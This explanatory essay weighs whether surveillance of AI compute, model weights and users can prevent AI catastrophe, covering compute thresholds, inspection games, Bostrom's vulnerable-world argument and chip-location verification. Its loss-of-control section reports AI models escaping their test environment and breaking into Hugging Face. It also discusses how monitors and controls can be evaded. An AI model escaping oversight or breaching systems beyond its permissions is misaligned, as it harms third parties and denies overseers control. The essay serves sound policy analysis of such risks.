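# Whether compute and model surveillance can reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI

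## What would be watched, and against which dangers?

Compute and model surveillance is the monitoring of the chips that train and run AI models, the files that hold finished models, and the people and organisations that use either. Its proponents hope governments could use it to spot a coming catastrophe early enough to prevent it. The law already provides for some of it. Since August 2026 the European Commission can demand access to the most powerful AI models on the European market, and California requires large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. Much of the rest has only been proposed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), for instance, found several designs for chips that count their own operations but no working prototype.

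### Chips, training runs and weights

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for AI work in data centres, and developers link thousands of these chips to act as one machine.

During training, those chips work through an enormous body of text or other data and adjust billions of numbers until the model's predictions improve. The numbers that result are the model weights. Saved as a file, the weights are the trained model, and whoever holds the file can run it, given enough chips. Running the finished model is called inference. The two activities differ greatly in size. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put the need for running one copy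 of a large model at perhaps a few dozen chips, against tens of thousands for training it. (Inference for all users together is another matter, and takes up most of the industry's compute.)

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, among the three or four models that had by then taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, so 20,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would complete 10^25 operations in about two weeks. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. They also describe a Microsoft data centre in Iowa, of the type that OpenAI used for GPT-4, that probably has a capacity above 100 megawatts. Only about 140 data centres worldwide were in that class in 2023.

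### What there is to watch

A monitor can watch hardware, including who buys the chips, where they are, how much power they draw, and perhaps what kind of work they are doing. It can track where copies of a model's weights are and who can access them. It can also watch people and organisations through know-your-customer checks on those who rent chips, the records of companies that sell access to models, and reports from developers and their employees.

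None of this monitoring involves reading a model's reasoning. Developers do study the text in which a model works through a problem, and researchers try to decode the calculations inside it, but these are safety techniques for people who already have access to the model. Outside inspectors cannot yet rely on them because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, current techniques are inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to another party. The board thinks outsiders could check, now or soon, the amount of compute, its rough location, the source of training data, and whether a developer followed its declared safety tests.

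### Three dangers

The word "catastrophe" covers at least three different dangers here, and monitoring that suits one may miss another entirely.

**Misuse** means a small group using a capable model for a biological or cyber attack. The group needs only an account with an AI company or a copy of a model's weights, plus very little money, and doesn't have to train anything. In a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the open-weight model GLM 5.3 (anyone can download its weights) built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did so by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Computing on that scale cannot be detected from power bills or satellite images. The parties that can usefully watch for misuse are the company that hosts the model, which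 can see the requests, and the suppliers of whatever else an attacker needs, such as made-to-order DNA.

**Secret development** means a state or company training a dangerous system in breach of a law or an agreement. The scale of the activity makes it easier to detect, but the people responsible are rich, patient and actively hiding it. The case for hardware monitoring is strongest here, since a secret project still has to get chips and electricity from somewhere. Employees can also report it, and the UN board includes whistleblower protection among its four routes to verification.

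**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts outside the control of the people running it. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A perfect register of the world's chips would not have helped, because OpenAI was already known to have a great many. The missing safeguards were a way to see what the company's agents were doing and a duty to report incidents quickly.

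Sastry and colleagues had raised this possibility two years earlier. They argued that the risk could be worse with models a company uses only internally, since those may more easily reach private code and even their own weights. The EU's law may cover some of these models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the law excludes a model they never release. Hardware monitoring would become relevant again if a model escaped and had to run somewhere else. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if regulators could trace harmful outputs to a particular model, they could ask the compute provider to shut it down.

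These dangers overlap. For example, secret development can lead to misuse if a thief steals the weights of a secretly trained model. But a proposal to reduce "catastrophic AI risk" by tracking chips mostly addresses secret development, and it makes sense to judge it on that.

### The case for compute as the point of control

The standard argument for watching compute comes from a paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. The OpenAI connection is a fair reason for suspicion, as Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper.

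The case for watching compute is partly that the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) are harder to control. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost, whereas compute is physical. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are hard to compare and have civil liberties.

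Compute also strongly affects how well a model performs, and the case for monitoring it depends on this. Sastry and colleagues cite data showing that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Developers paid for this growth because more compute produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task, the loss L, falls as a power of training compute C, roughly L ∝ C^(−α) for some small positive α. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by about the same proportion. Sastry and colleagues caution that these laws predict error on the training task and do not always reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular ability, such as finding security holes.

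Granting that compute matters, Sastry and colleagues claim that it has four properties which make it governable.

Large-scale computing is detectable because tens of thousands of chips fill a building the size of several football fields and need industrial cooling and a power supply that requires approval. The paper concedes that a determined state could hide such a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing, since most large ones also do ordinary work.

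Compute, unlike model weights, is *excludable*, because whoever physically holds a chip can stop others from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and two customers cannot use the same chip at the same time.

Compute is *quantifiable*. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory. Measuring a training run is less straightforward. Sastry and colleagues note that the methods are not fully standardised, and developers increasingly train with less precise numbers, which chips process faster, so two runs with the same FLOP count may need quite different amounts of hardware.

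Finally, compute comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines. Most of the finished chips go into data centres, and outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the sites that can train a large model. A government with influence over a handful of firms can therefore affect nearly the whole supply.

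These market figures date from 2020 to 2025, and at least the design stage has become less concentrated since. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, but Google's TPU chips are now a serious alternative, and Bogaart and colleagues report that TPU shipments recently doubled in a single quarter. Geography still favours an American-led regime. By the same group's count, 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. China's small share is less reassuring given how fast total capacity is growing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued and China kept its 10% share, in two years China would have about as much AI compute as the whole world has today.

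Sceptics can fairly object that all four properties apply only to compute in bulk. A few dozen chips in an office are about as easy to hide as any other computers, and some specialised models need little compute even for training. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train. Sastry and colleagues accept this and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. But they argue that once weights exist, copies can spread to places that no regulator will find, so the training run may be the last point at which the whole problem is in one large building. This seems a good reason to watch training, but it gives very little reason to expect that watching compute will help much afterwards. It also depends on dangerous models continuing to need large training runs, which is now disputed.

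### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide when legal duties apply. The duties apply above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. The threshold spares small developers, and a developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", as Ansari explains. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Fines run up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in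 July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, more than any model had used by then, and also required companies to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as one in which companies design and disclose their own risk practices while public bodies get powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These state laws may not last, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of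 state laws*, June 2026).

The 10^26 FLOP threshold began to look too high on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less compute than that to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thinks a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has argued for 10^25. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company's count includes the later stages of training, and treats the news as very bad for international agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used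 more than 10^26, since the statement covered only "most" models.

Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold instead, to 10^26, on the grounds that a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Both complaints can be true, because rising budgets bring ordinary models above a fixed threshold, while more efficient training can let dangerous ones stay below it.

Some developers are considering other measures. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but also listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss is unaffected by the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code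 and solving science problems.

Whichever measure lawmakers choose, they currently rely on developers to report it. Ansari looked at the EU, the United States and Britain (which relies on voluntary testing) in April 2026 and found that none had an independent technical means of checking reported compute, or of establishing that a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs. The EU's new powers to demand documents help somewhat by making it riskier to lie, but the documents still contain the company's own count. Outsiders widely overestimated how much compute Anthropic was using until the company chose to correct them through McCandlish's statement.

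## When does watching prevent a catastrophe?

Even if regulators could check every figure that developers report, that alone would not prevent a catastrophe. For monitoring to prevent one, the dangerous activity must pass through something the monitor can see, the monitor must flag it, someone must recognise that it is dangerous and not a fault or a harmless oddity, and someone must stop it in time.

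### A chain of four conditions

People who guard nuclear material work with nearly the same list. A training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, splits an imagined theft into steps and scores each one for the chance that guards detect, assess, engage and neutralise the thief. In its example, the theft takes 130 seconds and the guards need 50 to respond. If an alarm sounds as the thief gets through the building's door, 75 seconds remain and the guards can intervene. If the first alarm comes from the opened containers, only 35 seconds remain, which is too few. Even a perfect sensor on the containers wouldn't prevent the theft, though it would help the police afterwards.

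Assessment is a separate step from detection because weather and other conditions can set off false alarms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Assessment*, requires operators to establish whether each alarm is genuine.

Some invented figures illustrate how the conditions combine. Suppose that 70% of dangerous training runs use chips the monitor can see. The monitor flags 80% of those runs, analysts recognise 70% of the flagged runs as dangerous, and governments stop 60% of the recognised runs in time. The chance of stopping any one dangerous run is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.24. The system fails about three times in four, even though each condition holds more often than not. If governments stopped every run that analysts recognised, which would fix the weakest condition, the chance would rise only to 0.39. For the system to stop 90% of dangerous runs, each of the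 four conditions would have to hold about 97% of the time.

This calculation overstates the chance of detection because it assumes that violators choose their methods at random. A sensible violator would choose the method least likely to be detected. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a regime's chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly its chance on the route where it is weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of illicit runs in registered data centres and 10% of those elsewhere, a careful violator would run them elsewhere and face a 10% risk. The rule is approximate because the route that is easiest to hide may also be slow or expensive, and a violator might split one large violation into several small ones.

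Using several detection methods helps when they cover the same route. If customs records, power bills and a whistleblower each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a project, at least one would expose it 87.5% of the time. Whistleblowers are especially useful because they can expose almost any kind of violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews for checking claims about models, development practices and chip production.

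### How early is early enough?

Much of the technical work on verification covers only detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for enforcing AI agreements, leaves open what response should follow. Arms controllers have been more careful about this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaties that distinguished between collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

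Gan modelled an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, with one country six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which stays paused. Because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, a follower that waits a year before cheating catches up in 8.6 months, and one that waits two years catches up in 5.7. Inspectors who reliably find violations within ten months would therefore detect cheating in time if it began at the start of the pause, but could be too late if it began a year in.

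The exact months come from a scenario, not from measurements of either country, but the direction seems right for any agreement that stops training while letting the stock of chips grow. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and base their timeliness goals on how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon.

### Rare events and false alarms

Dangerous cases are hard to recognise partly because they are so rare. For example, a regulator might watch 10,000 training runs a year, of which 5 are illicit. If its detector flags 95% of illicit runs (its detection rate) and 1% of innocent ones (its false-alarm rate), it would flag on average 4.75 illicit runs and about 100 innocent ones. About 5 of the 105 alarms would therefore be real.

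In general, if a fraction p of runs is illicit, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

When p is tiny, a better detection rate barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Here, catching all 5 illicit runs would still leave the regulator with 100 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,100.

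A regulator could manage a hundred investigations a year. It could also run a second, independent check on everything the first one flagged. If that check confirmed 90% of the illicit runs and wrongly confirmed 10% of the innocent ones, about 4 of the remaining 14 alarms would be real, but the overall detection rate would fall from 95% to about 86%. The gain also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a lawful but secretive defence project, for example.

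The same error rates would be much harder to tolerate when monitoring people. A 1% false-alarm rate across 100 million users of an AI service means a million false alarms, too many to investigate individually.

### One attacker or twenty

The chance of preventing a catastrophe also depends on how many people try to cause one. If a system stops any one attacker with probability 0.9, and 20 attackers try independently, the chance that it stops all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. To stop all 20 with probability 0.9, it would have to stop each one with probability 0.995.

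Whether that is alarming depends on how much harm one successful attack does. Blocking 18 of 20 attempts is a good result for a bank facing fraud, but a failure for a government facing engineered pandemics. The attackers may also not be independent. If they all run the same stolen model on untracked chips, they will tend to succeed or fail together. The chance of stopping all 20 is then closer to 90%, but if the defence fails, all 20 may succeed.

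### When the fear of getting caught is enough

These calculations assume that people will attempt a violation whatever the risk of getting caught. Many won't, so a monitor can deter violations that it would probably have missed. Game theorists study this with "inspection games", in which an inspector tries to deter someone who would gain by breaking a rule.

In the simplest version, set out by Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a state gets nothing for complying, gains d if it cheats unnoticed, and loses b if the inspector catches it. Call the chance that the inspector misses the violation β. Cheating is worth dβ − b(1 − β) on average, so the state prefers to comply when

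β < 1 / (1 + d/b).

If the gain equals the penalty, the inspector has to catch more than half of violations. If the penalty is four times the gain, catching more than 20% is enough. If the gain is four times the penalty, the inspector has to catch more than 80%.

Deterrence is the best argument for imperfect monitoring. In the invented chain above, analysts recognise about 39% of violations, including those that governments then fail to stop. The 39% figure is the relevant one for deterrence because violators can be punished afterwards, and a penalty of about 1.6 times the gain would make cheating unattractive. A system that could intercept only a quarter of attempts might therefore face very few attempts. The argument weakens if a successful violation makes the violator too powerful to punish, as many people fear a secret AI project would, because governments must then detect the violation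 in time to stop it.

Deterrence also depends on how people behave. Avenhaus applied a similar model to ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the ideal chance of a check is the fare divided by the fine, so a €3 fare and a €60 fine would mean checking one trip in twenty. Munich's figures roughly matched the formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. AI companies that know exactly what a monitor looks for would have a similar advantage.

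False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. If everyone complies, every alarm is false, so the inspector is tempted to stop inspecting, which would make cheating worthwhile. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this by always inspecting and credibly announcing in advance how many false alarms it will accept. This is a reason for an AI agreement to make inspections a fixed obligation rather than leave them to an agency's discretion.

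Raising penalties instead of hiring more inspectors may save money but weaken detection, because inspectors also respond to incentives and may relax when they expect harsh penalties to deter violations. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the largest penalty combined with minimal detection effort deters best. In a reply described by the economist Spengler, George Tsebelis showed that Becker's result holds only if the chance of detection is fixed.

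In Gan's model, deterrence can leave a large risk. With illustrative values for what each country gains and loses, a 32% chance of detection in time is just enough to deter secret development. A country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would willingly pay for. Gan has no evidence for the values that the two governments place on survival and control, so these percentages are not forecasts. But a government relying on deterrence at this level would depend heavily on its rival making the same calculation.

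Some people don't weigh the risk of being caught and punished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of suicide terrorists, who are difficult to punish afterwards.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if mass destruction became easy. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom imagines "easy nukes", a history in which Szilard finds that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

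Most of the usual defences fail in this case. Scientists cannot keep the secret, because others will rediscover it and explaining why it must be kept gives it away. Governments cannot remove glass and batteries from the world. Deterrence fails because of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

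Bostrom thinks that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, so halving the number would prevent devastation only in a narrow range of cases.

The remaining option is to catch plotters while they prepare. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. He also argues that waiting for proof of danger may not work, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. States could in theory build it early and leave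 it mostly unused, though he accepts that even this would make oppression more likely.

Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless states become far better at preventive policing and at cooperating with each other. He leaves open whether this is true, and makes no overall judgement on whether such surveillance would be worth having.

Because plotters are so rare, even a low false-alarm rate would catch many innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, achieving that ratio requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. A 1% rate would mean locking up 10,000 innocent people for each plotter.

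In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post responding to the paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is heading this way. He had seen no data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who calculated that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large teams. One reader objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. That objection seems stronger for AI than for bombs, because model weights are cheap to copy. Epoch AI's $1,000 browser attacks are closer to the evidence Hanson wanted, but a single result can't establish a trend, and breaking into a browser does far less harm than killing millions of people.

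Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases, which lawyers say make bad law. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that surveillance is only one possible way to prevent a catastrophe. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could also stop an engineered virus, and faster progress might produce them sooner. Tabarrok adds that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk, since governments have carried out many of history's largest killings.

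In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one of Bostrom's defenders replied that the "easy nukes" thought experiment stipulates a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so protective equipment has already failed. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is then necessary only by definition. Both seem right, so the thought experiment can't settle how much surveillance the real world needs. That depends on whether real technologies have antidotes. Another commenter noted that inventing an antidote isn't enough, because an attacker may need to use a weapon only once while defenders must deploy the protection everywhere. For biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders and that AI may increase it.

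In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's framework but argues that repression may enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Fiction can't establish how large the effect is. But if surveillance raised the number of attackers from 20 to 40, the authorities would have to stop each one with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9 to keep the expected number of successful attacks at two. Ćirković would rather map dangerous technologies in advance, so that governments know which research to control.

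Such measures would also have no clear end. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that arguments like Bostrom's treat a risk that may be distant and uncertain as if it were a looming threat. Emergency powers against a particular enemy can lapse once the enemy is gone, but a future catastrophe will always be possible.

Bostrom sees a place for narrower measures where a dangerous activity has a bottleneck. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium, which has such a bottleneck. Running a model that anyone can download is closer to Bostrom's hypothetical nuclear weapon made from materials such as glass and a battery.

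### What each danger demands of a monitor

Few organisations can attempt secret development, so inspectors have the capacity to investigate false alarms. Most of those organisations also have a great deal to lose, so monitoring can deter them without catching everyone. This requires a reasonable chance of detection on every route, including unregistered chips, and enough time afterwards for a response that hurts the violator. Watching citizens more closely does little to stop a state from breaking its own promises. Bostrom thinks better surveillance might make arms agreements easier to verify, but finds it just as plausible that stronger domestic control would make conflict between states worse.

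Preventing misuse demands much more of surveillance. Many attackers may be hidden among a vast number of innocent users, and a few of the attackers won't care about punishment. A company that hosts a model can deter ordinary criminals and block some of the rest, but only on copies it controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls monitoring the use of a model difficult because inspectors would have to know about every running copy. It suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and watching that centre closely. If the weights get out, monitoring coverage collapses, and the remaining hope is to control other ingredients of an attack or limit the damage from one that succeeds.

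In a loss of control, the AI system may not respond to threats of punishment, but the company running it will, so fines can make the company more careful beforehand. Once something has gone wrong, the monitor must already be watching the system from inside the company and be able to shut it down before it does harm. Yearly audits and satellite photographs are too slow for that. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has the abilities and access needed to cause a catastrophe and only a trigger is missing. It considers avoiding that state implausible, given the economic and strategic pressures, and concludes that several layers of safeguards would have to hold for as long as the system is in service. Even safeguards with a 99% chance of holding in any given year would have only a 61% chance of holding for fifty years.

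## Can regulators know where the chips are?

Regulators who rely on chips to monitor AI have to know where the chips are. The United States has lost track of a large number of advanced AI chips, even though it has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. Locating chips should be one of the easier parts of monitoring, because each is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars and leaves the factory with a serial number.

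### How many chips reach China

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about as much compute as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. If every chip matched an H100 and all of them worked together at 40% of full speed, they could complete 10^26 FLOP in under a week. (In reality they are presumably scattered among many owners.)

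Nobody has counted these chips. US prosecutors and investigative journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding those up gives a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and at CNAS, a Washington think tank, have used such reports to build statistical models of the whole trade. The result depends heavily on h, the share of smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = known cases / (1 − h).

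The total is twice the known amount if half the trade stays hidden, and ten times if 90% does. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, says the hidden share is the main source of uncertainty.

Public records show only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. First, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, with most of the purchases hidden inside much larger contracts. Second, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third route runs through companies with obscure owners,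 such as Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China.

The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price 450,000 chips would cost about $13.5 billion, so the purchases and shipments Kondi documented on the first two routes come to roughly 0.1% of the estimate. Kondi expects the true volume to be higher, because the findings include only chips that the documents mention explicitly. A *Financial Times* investigation, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, provides a better cross-check. It found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. Two years at that rate would be $8 billion, or about 270,000 chips at the universities' price. This is well short of 450,000, but it makes a figure in the hundreds of thousands believable.

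Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them, and said the company was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

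Both of Huang's statements at the hearing could be true, because chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them can divert it. Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that smugglers typically buy chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

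The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, looks for diversion in trade data, intelligence, tips from companies and visits to foreign buyers. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can expose a diversion in transit but is less useful once a buyer has unpacked and installed the chips. Methods that involve the chip itself are meant to help at that later stage.

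### Locating a chip by timing its reply

GPS works badly for locating AI chips. Satellite signals may not reach a receiver inside a data centre, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of faking them at as little as $200. The paper instead recommends measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret cryptographic key and sends the result back. The server checks the signature with the matching public key, which establishes that the reply came from something holding that chip's key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. The server also records how long the exchange took.

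Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2.

A reply that arrives after 10 ms must therefore have come from within about 1,000 km of the server.

The formula gives only an upper bound on the chip's distance, because many things can slow a reply and almost nothing can speed it up. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and the chip takes time to compute its signature, so even a chip in the next building could take 50 ms to reply. The method is useful against smuggling because a smuggler can easily make a chip seem further away but has no easy way to make it seem closer.

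Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur when they are in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Even over a straight cable, a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 ms for a reply from Shenzhen. If the server accepts only replies that arrive within 10 ms, the chips fail the check. A relay in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't help, because the signals would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

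The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a 2 ms round trip, which is fast for an ordinary internet connection, would not rule out a site on the Chinese side. Using several servers helps, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at 10 km to 1,000 km. That is much less precise than GPS, but an export agency mainly needs to know that a chip is outside China, which IAPS considers much easier than finding an arbitrary chip anywhere in the world.

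Some location algorithms shrink the circles by assuming typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit of fibre. IAPS warns that a smuggler could defeat this with dark fibre, a private cable on which signals avoid the usual congestion and detours. Using the physical limit prevents this but makes the circles wider. Radio signals can exceed even that limit because they travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies in 10 ms could be up to 1,500 km away.

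The cost is small compared with the value of the chips. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 chips at the price the Chinese universities paid. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so the system may not need many new machines.

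### What a ping leaves out

Regulators can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press) gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's location signal would look the same in both cases. Customers can rent chips remotely, so a Chinese developer can use chips that have never left their approved address. Regulators have started to respond to this with a November 2026 rule that tightens restrictions on chip sales to third-party data centres in some countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

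A smuggler can also disconnect the chips from the internet, which stops them reporting. IAPS suggests treating a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, but lawfully held chips also stop when they break or lose their connection, and some lawful data centres are deliberately offline. If 1% of a million exported chips were not reporting for such reasons in a given month, BIS would have 10,000 cases to explain. It could reduce that number a good deal by looking for groups of chips from the same buyer that stop reporting together, since faults rarely affect a whole consignment. IAPS expects regulators to prefer monitoring chips in groups for this sort of reason.

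Another weakness is that a chip may already be in China, where American officials can't seize it, by the time it fails a check. They can still cut off the buyer and investigate the dealers, which may prevent the next diversion. But the diverted chip would keep working unless the manufacturer had built in a lock that disables chips whose location it can't confirm. IAPS mentions such a lock, but it goes well beyond location verification, and foreign customers already worry about back doors and "kill switches".

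### Which methods pass the test

In 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared chip-tracking methods for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, pings and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also did on accuracy or verifiability.

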